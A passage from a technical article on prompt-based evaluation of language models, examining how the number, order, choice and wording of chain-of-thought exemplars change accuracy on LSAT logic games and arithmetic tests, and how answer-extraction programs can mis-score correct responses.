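The number of exemplars affected the worst scores much more than the best ones. As the number of exemplars rose from one to five, the highest score stayed between 26.5% and 28.8%, while the lowest fell from 24.7% to 13.5%. The standard deviation between runs was about 2 points with one to three exemplars and about 5 points with four or five.

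Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because Malik tried only 28 of the 325 possible prompts. A pool of five exemplars gives $5!/(5-k)!$ different prompts of $k$ exemplars, which is 5, 20, 60, 120 and 120 prompts for $k$ from 1 to 5.

### The same exemplars in five orders

The prompts with five exemplars all contained the whole pool, so they differed only in order. Malik started with one order and made the others by repeatedly moving the first exemplar to the end. The appendix lists four of the five orders twice with different scores, apparently because they were run again. It identifies each exemplar by its dataset number, and the cookbook game is number 248.

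| First exemplar | Position of the cookbook exemplar | First run (%) | Second run (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 248 | first | 28.4 | 27.9 |
| 261 | second | 18.6 | – |
| 256 | third | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| 279 | fourth | 25.1 | 22.3 |
| 335 | fifth | 13.5 | 17.2 |

Two runs of the same prompt differ by 0.5 to 3.7 points, even at the thesis's default setting, which makes the model's output least random. This corresponds to a run-to-run standard deviation of about 2 points. If shorter prompts are equally noisy, the differences among the prompts with one, two or three exemplars could be due entirely to noise. Noise alone is unlikely to explain the gap between the best and worst orders of five exemplars, which averages about 13 points and appears in both runs.

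Malik noticed that the best prompts with three, four and five exemplars all begin with the cookbook game, which also scored highest on its own. More generally, a prompt's score went with how well its first exemplar had done alone, more than with any other position. The appendix bears this out:

| Exemplar | Accuracy as the only exemplar (%) | Average accuracy as the first of several (%) | Runs as the first of several |
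|---|---|---|---|
| 248 (cookbooks) | 28.8 | 27.2 | 5 |
| 279 | 27.0 | 25.1 | 6 |
| 335 | 26.5 | 20.9 | 5 |
| 256 | 25.1 | 19.9 | 7 |
| 261 | 24.7 | 21.3 | 4 |

The pattern comes mainly from the longer prompts. With two exemplars, the prompt that began with the cookbook game scored 24.7% and the one that ended with it scored 23.3%. With three, the figures were 26.5% and 26.0%. With four they were 28.4% and 17.7%, and with five they averaged 28.2% and 15.4%.

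The thesis suggests that this may reflect the "lost in the middle" finding, that models make better use of information at the beginning or end of a long text than in between. That is consistent with the cookbook exemplar doing best at the beginning, but the order that put it at the end scored lowest.

Rotating the exemplars can't show which position matters, because each rotation moves all of them. Whenever the cookbook game comes first in the five-exemplar prompts, number 261 comes last, right before the test question, so either placement could explain the good result. Swapping two exemplars and leaving the other three in place would have been more informative.

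### What 43 questions can settle

The repeated runs measure how much a score changes when the model answers the same questions again. They don't show how much it would change with 43 other questions. For that, the standard error has to allow for the five rotations of each question:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{43} \times \frac{1+4\rho}{5}}$$

Here $p$ is the model's accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between its results on two rotations of the same question. If $\rho = 0$, the 215 answers count as 215 separate questions, and the standard error at 25% accuracy is 3.0 points. If $\rho = 1$, the extra rotations add no information, and the standard error is 6.6 points. The thesis doesn't report $\rho$, but it is probably low for GPT-3.5, which was close to guessing.

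The standard error of the difference between two prompts' scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score, or somewhat less if both prompts tend to succeed on the same questions. So even with $\rho = 0$, the scores need to differ by about 8 points before luck is an unlikely explanation.

The best prompt beat zero-shot prompting by 5.5 points, or 12 answers out of 215, which falls short of that. The average single exemplar's 3.1-point advantage also falls short. All five single exemplars beat zero-shot prompting, which is mildly encouraging, but they were all compared with the same baseline run, which may have scored low by chance.

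The 13-point gap between two orders of the same five exemplars exceeds sampling error unless $\rho$ is above roughly 0.4. It is the largest of several possible gaps, so it probably overstates the true difference somewhat, but the second runs make it hard to dismiss. Exemplar order has the clearest effect in the GPT-3.5 experiment.

The scores also show a floor effect. A guesser would usually score between 15% and 25% on this test, and 18 of the 32 scores are in that range. GPT-3.5 had little ability on these games for a good exemplar to bring out, so the results are better evidence of how exemplars can do harm than of how much they can help.

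### Easy questions, hard questions and GPT-4

Malik also compared the accuracy of the best prompt for each number of exemplars at five difficulty levels. On the easiest questions, accuracy rose from 23.6% without exemplars to as much as 36.3%. Accuracy improved at most levels, but on the hardest questions some of these prompts did much worse than zero-shot prompting. Weak results on hard questions also lowered the scores of the prompts that didn't help overall.

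According to the thesis, an exemplar prevents careless mistakes on easy questions but imposes a plan that doesn't suit many hard ones. This explanation is plausible for logic games, where the best route to the answer varies widely, but the evidence is thin. The two percentages for easy questions match 13 and 20 correct answers out of 55, which would be 11 questions in five rotations each, and the comparison uses prompts already known to have scored well.

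Malik tested GPT-4 with four of the exemplar prompts, some that had worked well for GPT-3.5 and some that hadn't, and all four lowered its accuracy. GPT-4 scored 38% with the best of them, compared with 47% with zero-shot chain-of-thought prompting.

A nine-point drop is about the largest that chance could plausibly produce on this test, even if $\rho = 0$. The decline still seems likely to be real, because the 38% is the best of four attempts, which already favors the exemplars, and because GPT-4 also scored lower with one exemplar (28.3%) than with none (33.0%) on the full set of 413 questions. The size of the loss remains uncertain.

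This undermines the common practice of saving money by searching for good prompts on a cheaper model. Malik searched on GPT-3.5, assuming that the stronger prompts would also be stronger on GPT-4. The benefit clearly didn't carry over. The ranking may have, but the thesis doesn't give GPT-4's four scores separately.

### Other tests of the exemplar set

Ye's team randomly drew only one set of eight exemplars for the LSAT, so their three prompts there used the same puzzles but had different authors. They tested different exemplar sets on other tasks, including CLUTRR, which uses stories about family relationships. When code-davinci-002 translated each story into logic for a solver, accuracy with three exemplar sets was 68.3%, 67.9% and 68.0%. When the model wrote an ordinary program instead, accuracy with those sets was 58.9%, 59.0% and 57.2%. With 1,042 test questions, the standard error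 is about 1.5 points, so neither method shows a clear difference between sets.

Scores varied more on arithmetic problems that need a system of equations. The program method scored 43.4%, 41.4% and 37.1% with three exemplar sets, the first of which contains an exemplar that the researchers had swapped in to improve results. The solver method scored between 66.7% and 71.8%.

Ye and colleagues did not repeat the exemplar-set test with chain-of-thought prompting, so these results don't show that its scores on logic games would be equally stable. Both methods they tested use another program for some of the work. With the solver, the exemplars only have to show how to translate sentences, because the solver works out how to reach the answer.

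Wei and colleagues used chain-of-thought prompting with their three random sets of exemplars from GSM8K. The sets gave almost identical scores on GSM8K itself, but 53.9%, 60.9% and 54.2% on MAWPS, another collection of arithmetic problems. The third set's MAWPS score had a standard deviation of 4.7 points across exemplar orders, so order may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who had tested the sets only on GSM8K would have wrongly concluded that the choice of set didn't matter.

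A fuller comparison of the two choices comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, who built ten exemplar sets for each dataset and ran each set in ten orders. If $a_{ij}$ is the accuracy of set $i$ in order $j$, then

$$\text{order sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} \mathrm{sd}(a_{i1},\dots,a_{i10}), \qquad \text{selection sensitivity} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} \mathrm{sd}(a_{1j},\dots,a_{10j})$$

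Order sensitivity is the typical standard deviation of scores when only the order of the exemplars changes, and selection sensitivity is the same measure when the exemplars themselves change. Over 15 mostly small models, order sensitivity averaged 2.0 points and selection sensitivity 2.3. On GSM8K they were 1.4 and 2.2, and on MATH, a set of competition problems, 1.7 and 2.2.

Reordering the exemplars changed scores nearly as much as replacing them. The two effects are similar partly because both figures include any run-to-run noise and any variation that arises because some sets do well only in certain orders. Even so, someone who chooses puzzles carefully but leaves them in the order they were written is neglecting a choice of similar importance.

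### Why order matters

Most large language models process a prompt from left to right, so their internal representation of an exemplar depends on what came before it but not on what comes after. The first exemplar can influence how the model processes all the others, while the last is closest to the test question. Reordering the exemplars changes the context in which the model processes them, even though the words stay the same.

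One known cause of order effects is a bias towards an answer that several exemplars in a row share, which Wei's team suspected in the coin-flip prompts. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2021), cited by Wei's team, GPT-3's accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews ranged from 54.3%, near chance, to 93.4% depending only on exemplar order. The same bias could arise in logic games if several exemplars in a row ended in answer C, though the long rationale before each answer may weaken it.

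Order can matter on arithmetic too, where exemplars rarely share an answer. Shum and colleagues shuffled Wei's eight exemplars ten times on GSM8K, and the lowest score was 59.8%, compared with the published 63.1%. They don't give the other nine scores, so their result doesn't show how much a shuffle usually lowers the score.

Adding exemplars may make accuracy more sensitive to their order. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested exemplars with rationales on mathematics and on questions about detective stories, and found that accuracy varied more across five random orders as the prompt got longer. This agrees with the GPT-3.5 results on logic games, although Chung's prompts had up to 128 exemplars. In classification tasks, by contrast, order matters less as the number of exemplars grows.

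Their explanation is that random orders contain abrupt changes of subject. To measure this, Chung and colleagues represent each exemplar as a point $\mathbf{e}_i$ in a space where similar texts are close together. If $\mathbf{s}_i = \mathbf{e}_i - \mathbf{e}_{i-1}$ is the step that leads to exemplar $i$, the path turns there by an angle $\theta_i$, where

$$\cos\theta_i = \frac{\mathbf{s}_i\cdot\mathbf{s}_{i+1}}{|\mathbf{s}_i|\,|\mathbf{s}_{i+1}|}$$

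A small total angle means the subject changes gradually. On three kinds of mathematics problems, the total angle had a correlation of −0.55 with accuracy.

They also compared smooth and deliberately abrupt orders of the same exemplars. With 16 exemplars, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 80.4% of geometry problems in the smooth order and 72.7% in the abrupt one, so even a fairly recent model can be sensitive to order. With 128 exemplars, it solved 75.1% and 74.5%, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that smoothness matters more in longer prompts. The smoothness measure is also of limited use for a typical logic-game prompt, since five exemplars have only three turning angles.

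Probably no order is best in general. *OptiSeq* (2025) describes a case in which a small Llama model was given three exemplars in all six possible orders and answered correctly with only one order. The best order also varied between questions, tasks and models.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend searching for a good order on development questions, which are separate from the test. On mathematics and similar tasks, trying 64 to 100 orders was enough to find one with over 95% of the best order's accuracy. The chosen orders did beat the average, but this percentage is a poor guide to how much was gained, because an average order can also score close to the best. For example, if orders average 60% with a standard deviation of 1.4 points, the best of 100 would score about 63.5%, and an average order would already reach 94% of that.

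The search needed about 250 development questions before its results levelled off, and AR-LSAT has 231. Trying 64 orders on all of them would take almost 15,000 model responses, which is a lot of work to gain perhaps two or three points. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for a good set of exemplars that needs up to seven times fewer model calls than earlier methods, because it concentrates its trials on the sets that still look promising.

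### Similar, complex or varied puzzles

If there are many solved puzzles to choose from, a program can pick different exemplars for each test question, usually the ones whose text is most similar to it. Chung and colleagues compared the most similar exemplars with the least similar ones and with an unsorted set. The similar exemplars worked better than the dissimilar ones on bank customers' questions, but worse than the alternatives on geometry, number theory and the detective stories.

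This is probably because problems with similar wording may need different methods. Logic games are an extreme case, since their stories have almost nothing to do with their logic. Among Malik's sample games, one about a magazine's photo essays sounds most like the cookbook game, but it involves ordering the essays. A game about choosing three of seven workers for a project has rules much closer to the cookbook game's. A program that compares wording could easily pick the magazine game instead.

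*SALA* (2026) argues that an exemplar should share the logic of the test question and not just its topic. *Problem-Solving Logic Guided Curriculum In-Context Learning for LLMs Complex Reasoning* (2025) offers a rule for this. It describes each problem as a sequence of operations and accepts an exemplar only if its whole sequence matches the start of the test question's sequence. The rule would be difficult to apply to a logic game that one author solves forwards from the rules and another solves by testing options, because the same question then has two sequences. Matching the type of game and the type of question is cruder, but it doesn't depend on how the question is solved.

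Complexity usually means the number of reasoning steps in the rationale. Shum and colleagues compared Wei's exemplars, which have two or three steps, with eight exemplars of nine steps each. On GSM8K, the long exemplars did much better on problems that needed many steps and worse on simple ones. Overall accuracy was about 60% with the long exemplars and 62% with the short ones, so an evaluator who looked only at the totals would miss that the two prompts succeed on different questions.

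This doesn't quite agree with the results on logic games, where exemplars that were "not too easy" helped most on easy questions. Difficulty and length may be different things here. A logic game can be hard because it needs one non-obvious deduction, and a long rationale for another game won't show that deduction.

A mixture of short and long exemplars seems a sensible compromise, and the mixture that Shum's program selected beat both uniform sets. But the program had optimized that set for accuracy, so the mix of lengths can't explain the whole gain. With a pool of only 10 candidates, the program's selection was no better than the hand-written exemplars, and it was better only with 20 or more.

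Exemplars can also vary in the reasoning they show. According to *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025), exemplars chosen one at a time may each be relevant but together leave out something the solver needs. The alternative is to choose a set that covers all the patterns of reasoning.

The error analysis in Malik's thesis suggests which patterns an LSAT set might cover. Besides having trouble with conditional rules, both models failed all three checked questions that depended on a group-size limit, such as "at least four employees". GPT-3.5 also struggled with rules of the form "either K or N, but not both". An exemplar for each of these patterns would be a reasonable choice, but it's a guess that they would help. The pool of five exemplars already covered several hybrid types, and using more of it didn't raise the average.

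### Making the choices

For logic games, the first decision is what the score should represent. If the test mixes sequence, grouping and in-and-out games, a set of in-and-out exemplars may favor that type. Either the exemplars should cover all three types or each type should have its own prompt. The exemplar questions must be excluded from the test. It's safer to exclude other questions about the same scenario too, since a rationale that works through the whole game may reveal their answers.

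One exemplar is a sensible starting point. With GPT-3.5, single-exemplar prompts had the highest average score and the smallest spread, and the best five-exemplar prompt did no better than the best single-exemplar prompt. A second exemplar is worth adding only if it raises accuracy on development questions. Reasoning models may be an exception. Chung and colleagues found that the geometry accuracy of Qwen3-14B, a small open reasoning model, rose from 66.2% with 16 exemplars to 73.1% with 128. But 128 rationales as long as the one for the cookbook game would come to more than 50,000 words, which is more than a person could reasonably write by hand.

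In the same study, the content of the rationales made little difference in the shorter prompts. When Chung's team replaced every rationale with a copy of the first one but kept the questions and answers, two Qwen3 models scored no lower with 16 exemplars, and 1.3 and 2.5 points lower with 128. Choosing a set of matched puzzles may therefore be less worth the effort for such models.

The order should be a deliberate choice too. Varying the answer letters from one exemplar to the next takes no extra work and removes one known source of bias. Some GPT-3.5 results support starting with the exemplar that works best on its own, but they come from a pool of only five. With more than three exemplars, testing a single order is too little evidence for a score, because another order might change it by ten points.

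### How a bad set shows in the outputs

A score below chance is one of the clearest signs of a problem other than weak logic, which alone doesn't usually push a model that low on rotated options. Over its two runs, the worst order of five exemplars got 66 of 430 answers right, or 15.3%, when guessing would get about 86. Malik read the outputs and found that some of the long prompts failed because GPT-3.5 could no longer identify the task for the sixth puzzle. If about a quarter of the responses contained no usable answer and the rest were guesses, the score would be about 15%. Counting the responses that lack the closing phrase is a quick way to check.

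Other signs appear in the reasoning. Very short rationales with missing steps may mean that the exemplars are too easy. Names from an exemplar can turn up in the reasoning about another puzzle, such as a cookbook in the game about cake layers, and a program can search for them. If every response follows the same plan, the model may be copying it from the exemplars even when the question doesn't need it, for example by setting out two scenarios when the question only asks for an acceptable schedule.

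Exemplars can lower a model's accuracy without any single response showing it. GPT-4 probably lost accuracy with all four of its prompts, but readers could only tell by comparing those results with a run without exemplars on the same questions.

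## Wording, level of detail and answer format

Some researchers have edited the exemplars, usually a single set, to change one feature at a time, such as the level of detail or the order of the statements, rather than changing the author. Most of their tests used arithmetic, so applying the results to logic games is partly guesswork.

### Shorter rationales by the same author

One such test uses the concise second set of arithmetic rationales that author A wrote for Wei and colleagues. The original rationale for the server-room problem has four short sentences. The concise version has two and starts with the multiplication. It also calls all 29 computers "new", although nine were already there.

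The team also tried exemplars that contained only an equation, only a row of dots as long as the equation, or the rationale after the answer. These are LaMDA 137B's accuracies in percent:

| Each exemplar gives | GSM8K | SVAMP | ASDiv | MAWPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 6.5 | 29.5 | 40.1 | 43.2 |
| Rationale, then answer | 14.3 | 36.7 | 46.6 | 57.9 |
| Concise rationale, then answer | 11.1 | 38.7 | 48.0 | 59.6 |
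| Equation, then answer | 5.4 | 35.1 | 45.9 | 50.1 |
| Dots, then answer | 6.4 | 28.0 | 39.4 | 41.3 |
| Answer, then rationale | 6.1 | 30.7 | 38.6 | 43.6 |

The concise style scored 3.2 points lower than the original rationales on GSM8K, losing about 40% of their gain over standard prompting. On the other three sets it scored 1.4 to 2.0 points higher than the original, though chance could explain each of these small gains.

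The number of steps probably explains the difference. GSM8K problems usually take several steps, while many in the other sets take one or two. Equation-only prompts kept most of the gain on SVAMP and ASDiv but none on GSM8K, which fits this explanation. In one GSM8K problem, a ping-pong player scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. With equation-only exemplars, the model wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points and then adding wrongly. With full rationales, it first worked out 4 × 1.25 = 5 and then reached the correct total of 9.

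Logic games are more like GSM8K in this respect, because one deduction often depends on another. An author who shortens an LSAT rationale should therefore probably trim the wording before removing any steps. The concise-style test can't confirm this, because A cut both words and steps.

The dots show that extra length by itself doesn't help. The last row shows that a rationale has almost no effect when it follows the answer. Moving A's rationales after the answer lowered accuracy from 99.6% to 50.2% on coin flips and from 77.5% to 0.0% on last-letter concatenation. A model writes from left to right, so its answer can't depend on reasoning that comes after it. Wei and colleagues point out that published explanations typically follow the answer, so an exemplar that keeps this order, such as one that opens with "C is correct, because", is in effect standard prompting with extra text.

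### Stating the constraints before solving

Ye and colleagues also tested a version of their method without the separate solver program. In this version, the model, code-davinci-002, first writes all the facts as equations or logical statements and then solves them in words. GSM-SYS is their set of arithmetic problems that need a system of equations.

| Method | GSM-SYS | GSM8K | CLUTRR |
|---|---|---|---|
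| Standard prompting | 21.0 | 22.2 | 41.2 |
| Constraints, then answer at once | 26.6 | 23.7 | 40.7 |
| Ordinary chain of thought | 46.5 | 62.7 | 40.8 |
| Constraints, then reasoning in words | 54.5 | 63.2 | 48.9 |
| Constraints, then a solver program | 69.4 | 71.7 | 68.3 |

On CLUTRR, a set of family-relationship stories, ordinary rationales were no better than bare answers, but stating the constraints first added 8 points, more than chance would plausibly produce on 1,042 questions. It also added 8 points on GSM-SYS, but practically none on GSM8K.

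Ye and colleagues divide the solving of such problems into parsing (working out what the sentences say), planning (choosing the steps) and execution (carrying them out). Many GSM8K problems describe events in an order that a solver can simply follow, so there is little to plan. A logic game lists its rules in no useful order, and an ordinary rationale makes the model choose its next step while it is still interpreting the rules. If the constraints come first, the model can translate one sentence at a time without a plan. It then has every rule in a short, uniform form just before the deductions start. A constraint-first rationale for the cookbook question might read:

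> M ≠ P. K = N. K = fall → O = fall. M = fall → N = spring. Given: M = fall. So N = spring, K = spring and P = spring. L and O are free. Therefore the answer is C.

This form also makes a misread rule easy for a person to spot, because a reversed arrow is more conspicuous than a reversed sentence.

However, restating the rules doesn't give the model a plan for solving the puzzle. Ye's team read 40 failures from each dataset, all on problems that the solver program had answered correctly and the model's own reasoning had not. Planning errors made up 72.5% of them on GSM-SYS and 47.5% on CLUTRR. The team did not run this version on the LSAT games. Malik's cookbook rationale also restates the rules before using them, and GPT-4 did worse with such exemplars than with none. Constraint-first order is a sensible default for logic-game rationales, but the evidence for it comes from other puzzles.

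### Wrong rationales with right answers

*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* tested whether wrong rationales sharply lower a model's scores, as they should if models learn logic from exemplars. The experiments used text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, on 800 GSM8K questions. In one exemplar, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The correct rationale adds 32 and 42 and subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one subtracts 32 from 42 to get 10, adds 35 to get 45, and then subtracts 6, a number not in the problem, to reach 39 as well. The researchers rewrote every rationale in the prompt this way.

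Accuracy was 48.5% with the valid rationales, 39.5% with the invalid ones and 15.4% with standard prompting. The paper describes this as keeping over 80% of the performance, but the invalid rationales kept 73% of the gain over standard prompting. The model's solutions looked much the same with either set of rationales, and when its answer was right its reasoning was nearly always sound, so it was not imitating the bad arithmetic.

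The paper concludes that validity matters little, which seems slightly too strong. On the 196 questions where exactly one of the two prompts led to the right answer, it was the valid prompt 134 times and the invalid prompt 62 times, a difference far too large for chance.

Other changes did more harm. Shuffling the parts of the rationales, so that results appeared before the numbers they came from, lowered accuracy to 23.1%. Replacing the numbers and wording with material unrelated to the question lowered it to 11.0%, below standard prompting. So the exemplars mostly showed the model, which could already add and subtract, a form of reasoning that starts from the facts in the question and builds each step on the previous ones.

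That last point limits how far the result applies to logic games. A model that can already handle conditionals may ignore a reversed one in an exemplar, just as text-davinci-002 ignored the bad subtraction. But GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 sometimes reversed conditionals even without such an exemplar, and a mistaken rationale could make this error more frequent, so an author still has good reason to check every step. *Contrastive Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2023) describes a deliberate use of mistakes, in which each exemplar has both a valid and an invalid rationale. In an LSAT exemplar, the invalid rationale could contain a reversed conditional.

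### Noise and deletions

Damaged exemplars may do no harm to more recent models for a different reason, which is that these models largely ignore exemplars. Cheng and colleagues added varying amounts of noise to exemplars for three Qwen2.5 models (7, 14 and 72 billion parameters) and tested the models on GSM8K and MATH. In most settings accuracy did not fall much, and the largest model sometimes did slightly better with noisy exemplars. Cheng's team suspects that these models solve the problems as they would without exemplars. If so, how well an author words the exemplars would hardly matter for such models.

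The wording of the exemplar questions can matter too. In *Noisy Exemplars Make Large Language Models More Robust* (2023), the researchers added typing errors, synonyms or repeated sentences to the test questions. Automatic synonym replacement, which produced sentences such as "She eats three repasts per day", lowered accuracy the most. When the exemplar questions were changed in the same way, accuracy generally recovered somewhat, though not for typing errors. The practical lesson is to keep exemplar puzzles in the same condition as the test puzzles. If the test games come from a scan with missing line breaks, tidying only the exemplars removes a useful similarity between the two.

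Deleting text shows more directly which parts of an exemplar a model needs. Alfageeh, Gopinath and Alipour (2026), in *How Much Prompt Is Enough?*, used delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the smallest input that still triggers a bug. The program splits the exemplar text into parts, deletes one, and keeps the deletion if the model's output still matches its output with the full text. It then tries smaller and smaller parts until any further deletion would change the output.

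The exemplar text had 1,749 characters and showed how to break a request for a Python function into numbered constraints and a logical formula. Across six models and two randomness settings, the program could delete an average of 65.3% of this text, ranging from 38.4% with one model to 87.3% with another. It most often kept the labels for prompts and constraints, the text of the constraints, and the formulas. It could delete 72.6% of the characters in the notes explaining how one request related to the previous one.

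This agrees with the results on invalid rationales, since what remained was largely the pattern of the output. But the task is to produce a particular notation, so the exemplar mainly serves to show that notation. The program also used the same two test cases to evaluate every deletion. If a rationale for a logic game were shortened this way, it might lose a deduction that was unnecessary for the two test cases but necessary for a third.

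The shortened prompts also varied in how well they worked on other models. At the less random setting, 22 of 30 transfers between models gave output in a usable form, and those averaged 78.1% accuracy. The shortest prompt, about 29 tokens (words or fragments of words), was among the worst to transfer. Exemplars trimmed using one model may favor that model, so they are a poor choice for comparing several models.

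### Separators, option labels and letter bias

Writers of multiple-choice questions can label the first option "A:", "A)", "[A]" or "Option 1:", put the options on separate lines or not, and ask for a letter, a number or a sentence. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, mention a case in which changing the labels from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Letter labels can also be ambiguous in logic games, because many games use letters as names. If five runners are called A to E, "B" can mean a runner or an option. Labeling the options 1 to 5 avoids this but makes the score slightly less comparable with published ones.

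Models may also choose some letters more often than others, regardless of the options' content. In some of Malik's settings, GPT-3.5 was right about 30% of the time when the correct option was E but only 17% of the time when it was A. Because Malik rotated the options, the E questions were no easier than the A questions.

The solve-or-guess model used earlier for coin flips gives an idea of how strong this preference is. Suppose that the model solves a share $s$ of the questions and otherwise guesses letter $L$ with probability $q_L$. Its accuracy when $L$ is correct is

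$$a_L = s + (1-s)\,q_L$$

The average over the five letters is $s + (1-s)/5$. If that average is about 23%, then $s$ is about 0.04, and GPT-3.5 would be choosing E in about 27% of its guesses and A in about 13%, or E about twice as often as A.

On a test without rotation, the bias changes the total only if some letters are correct more often than others. Suppose E were correct on 25% of the questions, A on 15%, and the other three letters on 20% each. A pure guesser with these preferences would gain less than one point. Letter bias matters more when the test is small or when different prompts produce different preferences. Malik found that the strength of the bias seemed to vary with the number of exemplars. Rotating the options avoids the problem but requires five times as many responses.

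### A correct solution that a program scores as wrong

A scoring program has to find the model's choice in several hundred words of reasoning. It usually searches for a few fixed patterns, and a small mistake in a pattern can cause it to mark a correct solution wrong. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) lists a typical set of patterns. The first matches the word "answer", then a space or a colon, then an upper- or lower-case letter, which the program takes as the model's choice.

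Suppose that a model gets the question about the six cake layers, where the official answer is A, and writes this:

> Marzipan is directly above lemon. Orange is above marzipan and below strawberry. Raspberry and strawberry are not next to each other. Now check each answer choice. (A) All three rules hold. (B) Raspberry is next to strawberry. (C) Lemon is above marzipan. (D) Orange is above strawberry. (E) Orange is below marzipan. Therefore, the correct letter answer is: A

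The solution is correct, but the pattern first matches at "answer choice", so the program takes the "c" of "choice" as the answer, records C and marks the response wrong. In the study that lists the pattern, a language model also read each response, and its reading took precedence over the program's, so this flaw probably didn't affect the scores.

The pattern alone could badly mislead an evaluator. Malik's rationales contain the phrase "Now let's look at each answer choice". If a model imitated it, the pattern would match the "c" in "choice" and record C every time. With rotated options, the measured accuracy would be exactly 20%, which looks like a floor effect. This error wouldn't occur with a second author who wrote "option" instead and ended with "Answer: A". The two prompts would then seem to show a large author effect even if the model solved the same questions with both.

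More patterns don't necessarily solve the problem. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) describes a program with 12 patterns and a filter for phrases such as "the correct answer is not B", and reports that errors were still common. *ABCD* (2026) reports that the first pattern in its program matched over 95% of outputs for most models but only about 70–80% for two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting such as missing spaces. It also describes the last resort used by MMLU-Pro, a popular benchmark, which is to take the last isolated capital letter from A to J as the answer. In a logic game, that letter could easily be the name of a runner instead.

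Evaluators also handle unreadable responses differently. The program in *ABCD* picks a random answer if the model gives none. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) counts a response without a readable option as wrong. Only 1.5% of its 345,600 responses lacked one, so the choice hardly mattered. If 20% of the responses to an LSAT test were unreadable, random answers would add 4 percentage points to the score.

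Some responses contain no answer for a scoring program to extract. Wei and colleagues report that small models often repeated themselves or never reached a conclusion. With chain-of-thought prompting, a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters scored 0.9% on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions on which random guessing would score about 50%. No scoring program could have extracted answers from most of the model's responses.

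### Is the spread only a scoring error?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the prompt sensitivity reported in the literature comes from how researchers score answers. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, using 12 differently worded templates. They scored the responses with each set's usual automatic method and again with an LLM judge, a second language model that is given the question and checks whether the response matches the official answer.

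The most striking result was on ARC-Challenge, where the accuracy of Gemma-2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, ranged from 25% to 90% over the 12 templates with the usual method. The standard deviation was 28 points with that method and half a point with the judge. The paper gives the judged range as 17 points, but 12 scores with that deviation can't differ by more than about 2.5 points, so the figure is probably a misprint for 1.7. Using the judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of the four open models under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

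This is a serious objection to studies that used the same kind of scoring. But for multiple-choice questions, the usual method in this study was to compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the options. That method doesn't involve extracting an answer from written reasoning, so the 28-point deviation can't be applied to few-shot chain-of-thought scores on logic games.

The MATH results are more relevant to exemplars, because Hua's team used few-shot prompts there and changed the exemplars from template to template. The usual scoring program extracts the written answer and checks whether it is mathematically equivalent to the official one. Scores varied little across templates with either this program or the judge, and the rankings were about equally stable. This suggests that a good extraction program can do as well as a judge and that these models were not very sensitive to the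 exemplars on mathematics.

Average scores can stay stable while many individual answers change. Three students also checked responses by hand for 50 questions from each set under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, correctness was the same under every template for 86% of the questions. The share was 68% for MATH and 52% for GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. So even with human scoring, correctness varied with the template on about half of the GPQA questions. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they may cancel out less well with only 43 test questions, as in Malik's experiment on in-and-out games.

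In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) examined models' internal representations and the probability of the correct next token, without extracting answers. Templates with the same meaning moved further apart inside the models instead of converging, and the template generally influenced the raw next-token scores more than the question did. Extraction programs therefore don't create all of the sensitivity. However, a change in probability doesn't always change the answer, and none of the models tested had more than 4 billion parameters.

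It isn't clear how far the objection applies to the differences between authors on coin flips. B's and C's prompts may have produced more unreadable responses than A's, or worse reasoning, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two. Wei and colleagues published LaMDA's inputs and outputs, so others could check at least part of this.

An LLM judge can also make grading errors. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages* reports that its judge gave too much credit on multiple-choice questions compared with human ratings, so the researchers went back to matching the letters. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two judging prompts with the same meaning led to the same preferred response on only 8 of 10 questions with one judge and 7 of 10 with another. That test involved choosing the better of two responses, which is harder than comparing a letter with an answer key. Hua's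 judge, by contrast, agreed almost perfectly with the students on multiple-choice questions, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of at least 0.98 on all three sets.

### Catching extraction errors

A useful first step is to separate the two parts of a score. If $v$ is the share of responses with a readable answer and $a_v$ is the accuracy among those responses, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times a_v$$

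when unreadable responses count as wrong. Suppose that two authors' prompts both have $a_v = 0.60$, but $v$ is 0.98 for one and 0.80 for the other. Their scores are 58.8% and 48.0%, and the whole difference comes from unreadable answers. This comparison is only approximate, because the unreadable responses may be to the hardest questions. It also misses wrongly read answers such as the C in the cake example, which count as readable.

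The exemplars are a convenient test for such errors. Their answers are known and the model is supposed to imitate their format, so the program should extract the right letter from every one. With the pattern above, Malik's cookbook exemplar would pass because its answer happens to be C, but an exemplar with any other answer would expose the mistake. A tally of the extracted letters would also reveal it. If nearly all of them are C on a rotated test, the cause is more likely to be the program than the model.

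It also helps to read some of the responses that the program marked wrong. If a person reads 50 chosen at random and finds no extraction errors, the true rate among such responses is probably below 6%. If there are errors, they are easy to fix when the responses have been saved. *SEPAL* (2026) describes how the researchers found that a rule for yes-or-no answers was too narrow, corrected it, and re-scored every affected response without running the model again. Their program searches for a final answer near the end of the response, and its tests include ordinary uses of "yes" and "no" that should not count as answers. They also record the program's version with every score. A comparison of exemplar authors needs to use the same version for all prompts, and any correction has to apply to every author's responses, including those whose scores already looked right.

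## Whether to use exemplars at all with current models

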